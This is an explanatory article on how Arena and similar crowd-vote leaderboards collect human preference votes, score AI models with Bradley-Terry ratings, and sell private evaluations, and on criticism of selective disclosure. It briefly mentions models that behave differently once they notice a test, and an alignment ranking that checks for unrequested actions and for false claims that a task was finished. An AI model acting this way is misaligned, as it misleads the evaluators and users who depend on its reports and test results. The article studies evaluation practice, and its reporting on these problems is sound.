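# Crowd rankings of AI models: how human preference votes are collected, sold and gamed

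## How votes become a ranking

A crowd ranking platform ranks AI models using many people's votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor picks the reply they prefer. Software turns these votes into a score for each model and publishes the scores as a league table. The largest such platform is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later took the name LMArena. The company that now runs it sells evaluations to providers, the companies and laboratories whose models it ranks. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes.

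Consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as a credible sign of quality, as Hays, Li and colleagues note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), an MIT study of how providers could exploit them. Whether the rankings deserve that trust is disputed. Much of the dispute is about how the platform pairs models and how large a lead must be to be meaningful.

### One battle, from prompt to reveal

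Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Its help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, from November 2026, describes the current steps. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer. The visitor can vote immediately or first send follow-up messages to the same two models. After the vote, Arena reveals the models' names and draws two new models for the next prompt, even in the same chat.

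In *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's main academic paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain its design. They put no ready-made prompts on the site because they wanted the questions people really ask. They asked for a choice between two answers rather than a mark out of ten, because thousands of strangers would never share one marking scale. Visitors who could not decide could click "tie" or "both are bad". The prompts, answers and votes make up the platform's preference data, and visitors must accept terms that let the platform release it.

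Anonymity is the most important rule. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that votes count towards the rankings only if they are cast while the models' names are hidden, which excludes votes from a separate side-by-side mode where visitors choose the two models themselves. Some models carry code names even after the reveal, because providers use the site to test unreleased versions.

Visitors can still try to identify a model by asking its name. Arena uses an AI classifier to find and discard such conversations, which removes less than 4% of all votes. It also reduces the number of prompts that appear far too often, which removes around 10% of votes. Since September 2025, it has also excluded voters whose choices look statistically arbitrary. These figures come from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a record of changes to its method.

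The same record describes a newer source of votes. In March 2026 Arena began converting a tenth of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model of their choice, into battles between two randomly drawn models. It has counted the votes from these battles since May 12. Voters in them favored the answer on the left, and a model did better when the earlier part of the chat had come from a model by the same company. Neither effect has to do with the quality of an answer, and Arena now estimates both and removes them from the scores of its text, vision, search and document rankings.

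### What fixed tests could not measure

Most tests of AI models in 2023 were static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored by a fixed rule. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, is a typical example. Static benchmarks dominated because they are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them.

The Berkeley researchers had just built a chatbot, Vicuna, and needed to know how good it was. People ask chatbots for things like a short story or advice on a difficult email, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched the platform, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues argued that evaluating answers to open-ended questions typically requires people to compare them in pairs. They wanted a system that could place a new model after relatively few trials and rank all models in a single order,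 even when there were too many pairs of models to test each pair properly. The first table ranked nine models, with Vicuna first, based on about 4,700 votes from one week.

Chiang and colleagues later added the problem of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. A fixed test can leak onto the internet, and models trained on the leaked questions will score well without being any better. Fresh prompts from visitors are harder to memorize. Expert-written questions are also expensive. GPQA, a set of 500 difficult science questions, cost over $120,000 to assemble, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024).

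Human voting is too slow for a developer who wants to compare versions of a model every few days. Developers can instead use an automated judge, an AI model that picks the better answer in place of a person. Li and colleagues built the best-known example, Arena-Hard-Auto (usually shortened to Arena-Hard), from Arena's data.

The researchers started with 200,000 prompts from the platform, removed duplicates, non-English text and longer conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. The researchers removed prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics with a low average. They took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics to make a test of 500. To score a new model, the judge model compares each of its answers with one from a fixed baseline model, an early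 GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates the pair on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, in case it favors whichever comes first. The 1,000 judgments cost about $20 at 2024 prices.

Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. Their main comparison, on 20 leading models from April 2024, gives a rank correlation of 93.2%. Both figures are high, but using them to assess a judge assumes that the human ranking is correct. If voters are biased toward some kind of reply, a judge with the same bias will get a higher correlation.

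### From wins to strengths

Counting each model's wins would be the obvious way to rank them, and it would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a single number, its strength, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. Write $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ for the strengths of models A and B. Then

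$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}.$$

Two models with equal strengths each have a probability of one half of winning. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary and only the differences between strengths matter.

Nobody observes the strengths directly. The software finds them by maximum likelihood: it looks for the set of strengths under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. If $v_{ij}$ is the number of votes for model $i$ over model $j$, it maximizes

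$$\sum_{i \neq j} v_{ij} \log \frac{e^{\xi_i}}{e^{\xi_i} + e^{\xi_j}}.$$

With only two models, the fit is easy to do by hand. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 battles against B. The best fit is the difference in strength at which the formula returns 0.64, which is $\ln(64/36)$, or about 0.575. With hundreds of models, the computer has to find all the strengths together, because a win over B counts for more if B has been beating C.

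A strength of 0.575 tells most readers nothing, so the published Arena score uses a scale that looks like a chess rating. Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, and describes the step as "purely cosmetic". On the chess scale the win formula uses powers of ten:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, and one unit of $\xi$ in the first formula equals about 174 points. The 64-to-36 result above therefore corresponds to a lead of 100 points.

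| Lead in Arena score | Expected share of battles won |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 26 | 54% |
| 56 | 58% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The highest-ranked models have similar scores. In March 2026, Hays and colleagues found that the first model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the twentieth, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points ($400 \log_{10}(0.58/0.42)$). On November 22, 2026, the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, stood at 1,527, seven points ahead of the second model and 26 ahead of the tenth. With ties split evenly, voters would prefer the leader to the tenth model in about 54 battles out of 100, a difference that someone who used both for an afternoon would probably not notice.

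### Why the running Elo ratings went

For its first seven months the platform used Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. Elo relies on the same win formula but gets to the ratings differently. After every game each player's rating moves by

$$K \times (\text{actual result} - \text{expected result}),$$

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and $K$ is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With $K = 32$, a player who beats an equal gains 16 points. A player who was already 100 points ahead gains only about 11.5 for the same win, because the formula expected it.

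The order of games matters under this rule, and recent games count most. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a released AI model mostly stays the same, so there is no reason for recent votes to count more than older ones. LMSYS, the group behind the platform, also had the complete record of battles and didn't need a method that updates one game at a time. The researchers had noticed considerable variation in the running ratings and tried to smooth it by replaying the battles in 1,000 shuffled orders, but this produced margins of error that were too wide. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, an update from December 2023, announced the move to Bradley-Terry. The ratings hardly changed, but they became more stable and the estimate of their uncertainty improved.

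The new method depends on models staying the same, but a company can alter the model behind a commercial service without telling anyone. LMSYS therefore stopped pooling votes for different versions of GPT-4. It was surprised to find that the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version that replaced it scored 1152, a gap that implies the March version would win about 57% of battles between them. Users may have preferred the older version. The gap may also have arisen because that version left the platform at the end of June and never faced later models, or because the platform's visitors had changed. To find out, LMSYS brought the March version back, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

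### Who meets whom

The platform has repeatedly changed how it pairs models. In the first week it matched models that the researchers expected to be close, then switched to drawing pairs evenly. By January 2024 it was again favoring close pairs, because an extra vote on those reduces uncertainty more. By then, GPT-4 Turbo had been compared with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles and with Meta's small Llama 2 7B in 106.

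The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't describe voters perfectly, so this unevenness affects the scores themselves as well as their precision. The scores end up fitting the pairs that meet most often better than the rest. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of being drawn. A vote from a pair that comes up once in a thousand battles counts ten times as much as one from a pair that comes up once in a hundred.

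Researchers at the University of Michigan tested several rating systems by fitting them to part of the vote data and checking the resulting rankings against the rest. They found that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that Glicko, a system common in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven (*AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, 2025). Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme that same month, July 2025. The new scheme widens the margin of error, because a few heavily weighted votes can now move a score.

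Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a public model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Public models typically have equal chances of being drawn for a battle, with adjustments. An earlier version from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentioned extra battles for new and leading models as one adjustment. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles include only public models. Arena states that the weighting keeps scores unbiased whatever these chances are.

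Weighting the votes can correct for how pairs are drawn, so long as every pair has some chance of meeting. A retired model has no chance of meeting a model released after it left, so there are no votes between them to weight. They have to be compared through other models that met both. This works if the battles form a connected network, with some chain of common opponents between any two models. If two groups of models never met, adding 500 points to every score in the first group would fit the votes equally well. A single battle between the groups would hardly help, because one group would have won every battle between them and the gap would have no finite best estimate. Battles with retired models still count towards the scores because they help connect the network.

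The 427 models on the text leaderboard form 90,951 possible pairs, so nine million votes average about 100 per pair. Hays and colleagues also give a range of tens to hundreds. Distinguishing two models seven points apart using only the votes between them would take roughly 9,500 votes.

The ranking therefore has to borrow evidence from other pairs, which assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. The Bradley-Terry model also fixes how often A should beat C. If A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%, each lead is worth 100 points, so A should beat C in 76%. But voters might prefer A to C only 60% of the time, perhaps because C is good at something that A is bad at. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best fit would then put adjacent models about 57 points apart and predict 58% for A over B, 58% for B over C and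 66% for A over C. The order would be right, but all three percentages would be wrong. Voters' tastes also differ, and giving each model a single strength averages over them in a way that resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how they fare against all the others.

The ranking still assumes that the voters and their prompts are a fair sample of the people and uses one cares about, and no weighting corrects for this. The voters are self-selected. In January 2024 the record held about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of the conversations in English. Changes to the site can also shift the mix. In May 2026 Arena began counting converted direct chats, which have longer and harder prompts and involve more programming, and it warned that scores might move slightly as it added the old ones. A model can gain or lose a few points this way even if the model itself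 hasn't changed.

### Margins, ties and ranks

Each Arena score carries a confidence interval, the ± figure beside it. Until July 2025 the platform computed these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new data set at random from the recorded votes, refitting all the scores, and repeating this many times to see how much each score moves. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. Chiang and colleagues had already recommended sandwich standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula only approximates how people vote.

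The top of one leaderboard snapshot from late 2026, as Arena published it, shows what the intervals look like in practice.

| Rank | Provider | Arena score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The intervals are about as wide as one would expect. With 4,273 votes between evenly matched models, the margin of error on the win rate is 1.5 percentage points, or about 10 rating points near the middle of the scale. Halving that margin takes four times as many votes. The intervals cover only random sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if the voters were badly unrepresentative. The ranking code that LMArena released also computes a 95% interval for each model separately, so on a board of 427 models, about 20 true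 scores should fall outside their intervals even if there are no other sources of error.

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, a rule LMSYS adopted in 2023. This treats a tie as evidence that two models are equal, when it may only mean that the question was too easy to separate them. Arena also offers a view that leaves ties out. In that view, the leader scores 1550 ± 13 on 3,309 votes, so a little under a quarter of its battles ended in a tie. The gap between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36, and an Anthropic model from outside the top ten moves up to ninth. The Bradley-Terry fit is a form of logistic regression, so it is easy to add terms to it. Arena uses such terms for style control, its correction for length and formatting.

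Arena changed how it ranks models with overlapping intervals on November 14, 2025, according to its blog. Before then, such models could share a rank. The formula in Chiang and colleagues' paper ranks a model at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, which would put the first three models in the table at number one. Arena now gives every model its own rank, in order of score, and reports the uncertainty beside it as a rank spread. The best rank in the spread follows the old formula. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is higher than this model's lower limit. The leader's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lies wholly above it, and two extend past 1516, so its spread is 1 to 3.

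Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a generous definition. The first and fourth models are tied because both spreads include rank 3, although their intervals do not overlap. The first and third are also tied, but they are 15 points apart, which exceeds the margin of error of about 12 on the difference, assuming independent errors. The four-point gap between first and second is well within the margin of error, but the rank column still lists only one model in first place.

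## Who collects the votes and what AI developers buy

Arena doesn't pay its visitors, but it lets them use leading AI models for free, including some that are not yet for sale. It uses their prompts and votes for its public rankings and for the private evaluations it sells to AI providers, so many of its customers are companies whose models it ranks.

In return for voting, visitors get answers worth a few cents at a time. Arena lists the median cost of a task for many models on its text leaderboard. In November 2026, it was $0.05 for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, and $0.24 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so a battle between them would produce about 29 cents' worth of answers. Early access to models may be a bigger attraction. Jan-Erik Asplund, in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an analysis for the market research firm Sacra, thinks people come for the unreleased models.

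Arena keeps prompts from every mode of the site, including direct chats and side-by-side comparisons. Arena says it may include conversations in public research datasets and private evaluations for providers, in both cases without identifying details. The company still advises people not to share sensitive information in their chats.

In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most of Arena's data records what people ask and how models reply, but not which reply people preferred. Angelopoulos likened voting on the site to democracy and told visitors that they were "guiding AI towards your values". The comparison is generous, because Arena has no register of voters and invites visitors to vote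 as often as they like.

### AI Evaluations

LMArena launched its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, on September 16, 2025, for "enterprises, model labs, and developers". Customers receive a detailed evaluation based on visitors' votes, a representative sample of the underlying feedback so they can check the result, and an agreed delivery date.

The main attraction for providers is testing private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model that appear on the site under an alias. Under its current policy, Arena gives each variant its own label and enters it in battles until its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Arena then privately sends the provider the result, along with conversation data to help improve the model, and removes the variant from the site. The provider may test several variants of one model and withdraw any of them early.

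Arena treats public models more strictly. Once it starts testing one, it won't pause or stop, and it publishes the score at the end. A provider can therefore see how several private variants did before it commits to a public result, and then publish only the result of the one it prefers. This practice is called selective disclosure.

Under its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena offered providers who tested a model privately a sample of up to 20% of the votes along with the rating. The current policy mentions conversation data but gives no percentage.

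Providers also want to know where a model wins and loses. Arena's text ranking has categories for math, coding and creative writing, and the company sorts some battles by the voter's likely occupation or by whether the prompt needs expert knowledge. This breakdown can show that a new version has improved at fiction but got worse at programming, even if its overall score hasn't changed. LMArena's January 2026 funding announcement, *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, lists "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data" among the things customers ask for.

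Customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts in an evaluation, according to Sacra. The public leaderboard, the battles and access to the models remain free, and a provider that buys nothing still gets a public score. LMArena promised at the launch to rate every publicly released model by the same method, whatever its own commercial interests.

The business grew very quickly.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Money raised | Valuation |
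|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | – | $100 million | about $570 million (implied) |
| January 2026 | $30 million | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | – | – |
| October 2026 | over $100 million | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

The May 2025 valuation is inferred from SiliconANGLE's (2026) report that the company's value had tripled in seven months to $1.7 billion. The October valuation comes from Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026). Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, led that round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

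Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The January figure meant sales of $2.5 million a month, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026), a podcast interview with Angelopoulos. Felicis, a venture firm that co-led the January round, had written that Arena was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. That figure was presumably annualized too, because less than four months of sales at $2.5 million a month would have brought in under $10 million.

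Income of this kind can also fall quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Angelopoulos acknowledged the revenue depends on consumption and, unlike subscription revenue, doesn't recur automatically. Sacra infers from the speed of the growth that a few AI laboratories and large enterprises supplied most of the early revenue. If that is right, losing one or two of them would hurt Arena's income. In October Arena said only that it had passed $100 million, which it had already announced in June.

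### Where 82 million votes went

The text ranking, which people usually mean when they talk about Arena, had 6,820,793 votes on June 10, 2026, about 8% of the 82 million total that Angelopoulos announced at the end of the month. The company runs more than a dozen rankings, including ones for search, web development and video, and image editing has drawn far more votes than text. The 82 million may also include votes that never enter a ranking, such as those from side-by-side comparisons.

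By November 16, 2026, Arena (2026) had 32,025,912 votes on 64 image-editing models, an average of nearly 16,000 for each possible pair. The text ranking averages about 100 per pair, probably partly because people can compare two pictures at a glance but need minutes to read two long answers.

Much of the image-editing total also comes from battles involving a single model. LMArena's *Image Edit Arena* (2026) listed a total of 22,296,805 votes on January 16, and one Google model had taken part in 10,267,110 of those battles, or 46%. If LMArena had drawn all 31 models equally often throughout, each would have been in about 6% of the battles. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026), which covers making pictures from descriptions, listed only 4,179,342 votes that month.

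Ten million votes added surprisingly little precision to that Google model's score. Its margin of error was ±3 points, compared with ±4 for another Google model with 411,013 votes. If random sampling were the only source of error, its margin would have been about ±0.2. The rest of the uncertainty presumably comes from the opponents, whose own scores are based on fewer votes, and from the weighting of unevenly drawn pairs. Arena's vote total is good evidence that the site is popular, but little evidence of how well it can distinguish between two text models.

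### Paid raters and rival voting sites

AI developers bought human judgments long before Arena sold them. Scale AI organizes workers to grade and annotate material for AI training. Mercor supplies paid experts for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding it for the kind of answer people have preferred. According to Asplund, both companies were still competing for this business in mid-2026, along with Surge AI and Prolific.

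A firm that pays its raters can choose them, for example by sending chemistry questions to chemists. It can also check their credentials and ask them to explain their choices. Arena can't tell its visitors what to ask, and it knows little about who they are. But its visitors bring questions they want answered, in quantities that would be very expensive to commission. Paid raters may be careless because they are hurrying to finish more tasks, while visitors may be careless because they lose nothing by clicking at random.

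Arena earns roughly $1.70 for each vote its unpaid users cast. This estimate divides revenue of $100 million a year by 60 million votes, since Arena's vote total grew by about 30 million in the first half of 2026. Customers must pay more than $1.70 for each vote they order, because many votes go to battles that nobody paid for.

Those votes still cost Arena money. Sacra's *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs* points out that the company has to pay for access to the models, for computing, and for the isolated environments in which AI agents carry out tasks. A visitor who chats without voting adds to these costs, though the prompts may still be useful. Arena converts some direct chats into battles to get votes from people who came only to chat.

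Other voting sites sell to the same customers. Design Arena launched in July 2025 with eight models and about 3,000 users. Sacra estimates that by August 2026 it had 5.3 million users and $60 million in annualized revenue, mostly from leading laboratories. The laboratories buy private evaluations, preference data, launch-day benchmarking and diagnostic analysis, while ordinary users pay nothing. This business model is very close to Arena's, and Design Arena's rapid growth suggests that the laboratories' demand for votes can support more than one company.

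Artificial Analysis, a testing service for AI models, also runs public votes. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes its ranking of image generators, in which members of the public judge head-to-head matchups. *Where models stand*, a comparison page from the AI company Reka, uses its video ranking to order text-to-video models. The leader there, HappyHorse-1.0, entered anonymously, and Alibaba later confirmed that it had made the model. Its 97-point lead over its nearest rival implied that it would win about 64% of their matchups, yet it had no public API, the connection that lets developers use a model in their own software. Arena would list a model like that only if visitors could use it in direct chat and the provider had publicly promised a general release within two weeks.

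### Choosing versions and training on votes

Providers test variants because they often have to choose between several candidates for release. LMArena had run more than 300 pre-release tests by April 2025, before it had a paid product. A provider learns from the votes how strangers react to a model when they don't know who made it, which its own engineers can't easily find out.

Choosing reliably between similar variants takes many votes. With the minimum of 1,000 votes, a score near the middle of the scale has a margin of error of roughly ±22 points. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about ±30 points if their errors are independent, which is wider than the gap between the first and tenth models on the text leaderboard. Reducing the margin on the difference to ±10 points would take more than 9,000 votes for each variant. Charging by volume suits these customers because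 a provider with two similar candidates has to buy far more votes than one whose new model is obviously better.

The same records can serve as training data. Each decisive vote links a prompt to a preferred answer and a rejected one, and developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will like. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Developers can also use prompts without votes to learn what people want from a chatbot and as practice questions. LMArena told visitors in June 2025 that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released". Researchers disagree about whether such data makes models better or merely raises their scores.

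### Paid by the contestants

On the podcast Frontier Systems, Angelopoulos defended the business by arguing that "every game needs a ref", because laboratories have an incentive to report their own results favorably and buyers can't rely on them to do it correctly. This is a good argument for having an outside evaluator, but it doesn't settle who should pay for one. In this case, the laboratories being evaluated help to pay.

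Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* treats the conflict as a threat to the company itself. Buyers have to believe that nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard, and even the appearance of favoritism could drive away voters and customers. Arena therefore has a strong commercial reason to be honest, but this protects the public only against bias that outsiders would notice.

Sacra compares Arena to Nielsen, the American company that measures television audiences. Broadcasters pay Nielsen for the figures that determine what they can charge for advertising, so this kind of conflict can last for decades without destroying a business. But advertisers also buy Nielsen's figures, and they will complain if the audiences look inflated. Businesses that choose between AI models could put similar pressure on Arena, and the more of its income they supply, the less it depends on the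 laboratories. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* recommends that evaluators generally earn more from such businesses and publish more about how they select models for comparison. It says Design Arena's controls help but leave the conflicting incentives in place.

When it launched AI Evaluations, LMArena promised to evaluate every model by the same method, reserve "a sizable portion" of its sampling for public and open-source models, keep important datasets and research public, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits and to teams whose models anyone can download. Its current policy makes the sampling promise specific by reserving 20% of battles for public models.

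When a private variant becomes a product, Arena marks any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A provider that wants a score before the general release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will sell. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. A provider must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days. Arena's April 2026 rules let a provider choose a public model's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the visitor's first message. The current rules no longer mention this option.

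Arena also publishes its ranking code, a list of retired models and a log of changes to its method. This makes it hard to sell a place outright, since a secret bonus for one customer would not be in the published formula. But outsiders can run the code only on the data they have. In January 2026 LMArena said that its visitors had contributed 50 million votes since the previous May, along with open data from 145,000 battles. The open data is about 0.3% of the total, which is enough to check the method on a sample but far too little to reproduce the whole leaderboard. None of the four commitments gives an outside auditor access to the rest of the data.

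The promise of equal treatment also covers only how Arena runs each battle, so a laboratory that can pay for 20 private tests will still learn more than one that can pay for two. This inequality is older than the paid service. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the platform, concluded that a handful of providers had received far more testing and data than the others. Arena replied that every laboratory has access to private testing and that larger ones submit more models because they develop more. Arena thus answered the charge of favoritism but conceded that access in practice depends on size, and charging by consumption can only strengthen that link.

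### What a high rank is worth

Providers advertise their ranks. In May 2026, Microsoft announced a new image generator under the headline *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena*. The August headline, *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena*, also listed three rivals that the model had beaten. The August post reported a gain of 79 points over the earlier model, which means voters should prefer the new one in about 61% of battles between the two.

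A provider can also choose which ranking to advertise. Microsoft's headlines referred to the text-to-image ranking. On the separate image-editing leaderboard, MAI-Image-2.6 was eighth in mid-November, though newer models had arrived by then, including Microsoft's own MAI-Image-2.7 in fourth place.

An alias used in testing can become valuable. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on the site as "Nano-Banana", and Arena (2026) still lists the August 2025 post that revealed which model it was. The name was still in use by November 2026, when the image-editing leaderboard included a model called Gemini Nano Banana 2.1.

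The effect of a rank on sales is hard to isolate, because a model that voters like would probably sell well without a leaderboard. Felicis, an investor in Arena, says that enterprises rely on outside evaluation when they decide which AI systems to deploy, but it has an interest in saying so. The leaderboard also steers buyers with labels. In November 2026 Arena called MiMo-V2.6-Pro a "Daily Driver" because it came close to the leaders at a tenth of the price. A provider can benefit from such attention even if its model ranks well below first.

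At the top, very small differences in quality decide which model ranks first. Meta's best text model was fourth on November 22, 15 points behind Google's leader, so voters would choose Google's model in about 52 battles out of 100. Meta could take first place if it won over two or three more voters in every hundred. It could do that by making the answers more accurate, or by finding out which tone and layout voters like.

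## Three views of what a crowd ranking is worth

Suppose Meta did win its extra voters by finding out which tone they like. Arena would say that Meta had improved its model. The 2025 audit's concern would be how many versions Meta had tried in private first, and whether a smaller rival could have done the same. Surge AI, which sells human ratings, would say that the votes were worth little to begin with. Most of the people making these arguments stand to gain if others accept them.

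### Arena's case for live voting

Arena defends its ranking mainly on the grounds that nobody knows the questions in advance. LMArena said that around 70% of prompts each month are new. The models are anonymous, and there are so many voters that no single person's taste counts for much. LMArena concluded that nobody can predict which prompts a model will face, however many variants its maker tests. That goes too far, because a developer can prepare for the kinds of questions visitors tend to ask without knowing the exact wording.

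LMArena considers unpaid voters a strength, while critics see them as a weakness. It thinks people vote without pay because they are interested. Some are specialists whom a labeling firm couldn't hire. When the company raised money in January 2026, Reuters quoted the same idea: to measure AI's real utility, "we need to put it in the hands of real users".

By October 2026 Arena had a newer argument. In its funding announcement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 quoted in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena warned that fixed benchmarks stop working once models notice they are being tested. An ordinary visitor's request should be harder to recognize as a test, because the visitor doesn't intend it as one.

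Arena also argues that tuning a model to voters' tastes isn't cheating. Many requests have no answer key, and the person who asked is usually the best judge of whether the reply helped. A provider that changes its model to match the phrasing, tone or code people prefer has given them more of what they wanted. LMArena wrote that when testing helps models suit millions of people, "that's a positive thing!" On this argument, tuning can't inflate a score, because the score measures how well a model pleases users.

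Arena held to this view even when it criticized Meta. A version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that ranked near the top in April 2025 turned out not to be the version Meta had released. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena objected to the labeling rather than the optimizing, saying Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference".

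The argument works well for a wedding speech, but less well when people ask a question because they don't know the answer. They may not be able to tell a convincing mistake from the truth, and they vote before acting on the advice. Arena implicitly concedes some of this. Its style control removes the effect of length and formatting, although voters may sincerely like both. In October 2026 it also added an alignment ranking, which checks whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. A visitor comparing two finished replies could easily miss all of these problems.

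In 2025, Arena responded to the charge of unfairness by saying that any provider could submit as many public and private variants as it liked, capacity permitting. It didn't explain who would go first if requests exceeded capacity. Laboratories already try out many versions before a release, and Arena presents its codenamed tests as a way to let the public influence the choice. Arena sees helping a provider find its best model as a service to everyone: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model."

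Providers pay Arena for these tests, a tension TechCrunch points out in its title, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena needs to look neutral, and it also needs providers to believe that voters' preferences are worth optimizing for, because a laboratory that stopped believing this would have little reason to buy the tests.

### A good method with unfair rules

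Singh, Nan and colleagues, who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accept crowd voting in principle. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, they said that large-scale evaluation by users, "done right", can provide a valuable signal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* credits the platform with filling a gap left by multiple-choice tests. It suggests that the problems may have built up gradually, through a series of design choices and concessions to large providers.

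Critics complain that some providers got more chances than others. A few companies benefited from selective disclosure, and their models appeared in more battles, which gave them more prompts to learn from. Arena also retired a larger share of open models, whose weights anyone can download, than of closed ones.

In early 2025 a single model from OpenAI or Google could take part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for any model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. Retirement rates were closer. By the audit's count, about 88% of open models had left the battles, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The audit and Arena disagree about whether open models get a fair share of the data, but they nearly agree on the size of that share, with the audit's estimates adding up to 38.6% and Arena's own statistics giving 40.9%.

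Singh and colleagues asked Arena to make five changes:

- publish every score permanently, including the scores of private variants;
- limit how many private variants a provider can test at once, for example to three;
- retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models, for example the weakest 30% of each;
- choose pairs according to how uncertain the result is, as Arena's founders had originally proposed;
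- list every model that it removes.

Arena accepted the milder proposals. It promised to mark retired models and to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would call the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. It did not agree to limit the number of variants or to publish their private scores.

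Willison, who writes about AI on an independent blog, mainly wanted to see the private scores. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), he asked for a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants its maker tested and the scores of those it held back. Arena had answered the audit by saying that it only publishes the score of the model a provider releases. Willison found this disappointing, and it does miss the point. The published score belongs to the released model, but readers can't tell how many variants the company chose it from.

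Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer, also became "a bit suspicious" of the ranking when a Gemini model came first by a wide margin despite doing poorly when Karpathy used it, according to The Decoder. Karpathy still thought it quite likely that Arena could "continue to iterate and improve within this paradigm", as quoted in Willison's post.

Eight of the audit's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete in the ranking. A ninth was at the Allen Institute for AI, which also enters models. The study began because Cohere's researchers noticed in 2024 that their open-weight model Aya Expanse seemed to get fewer battles than proprietary models did. The audit discloses this history, but a limit on private variants would still help a company of Cohere's size against larger rivals. Arena replied that Cohere did not lack access, since it had tested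 nine pre-release models in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. The audit counts four private Cohere variants on the main ranking between January and March, and reports that its own team entered them as experiments for the study.

### Faults that fairer rules would leave in place

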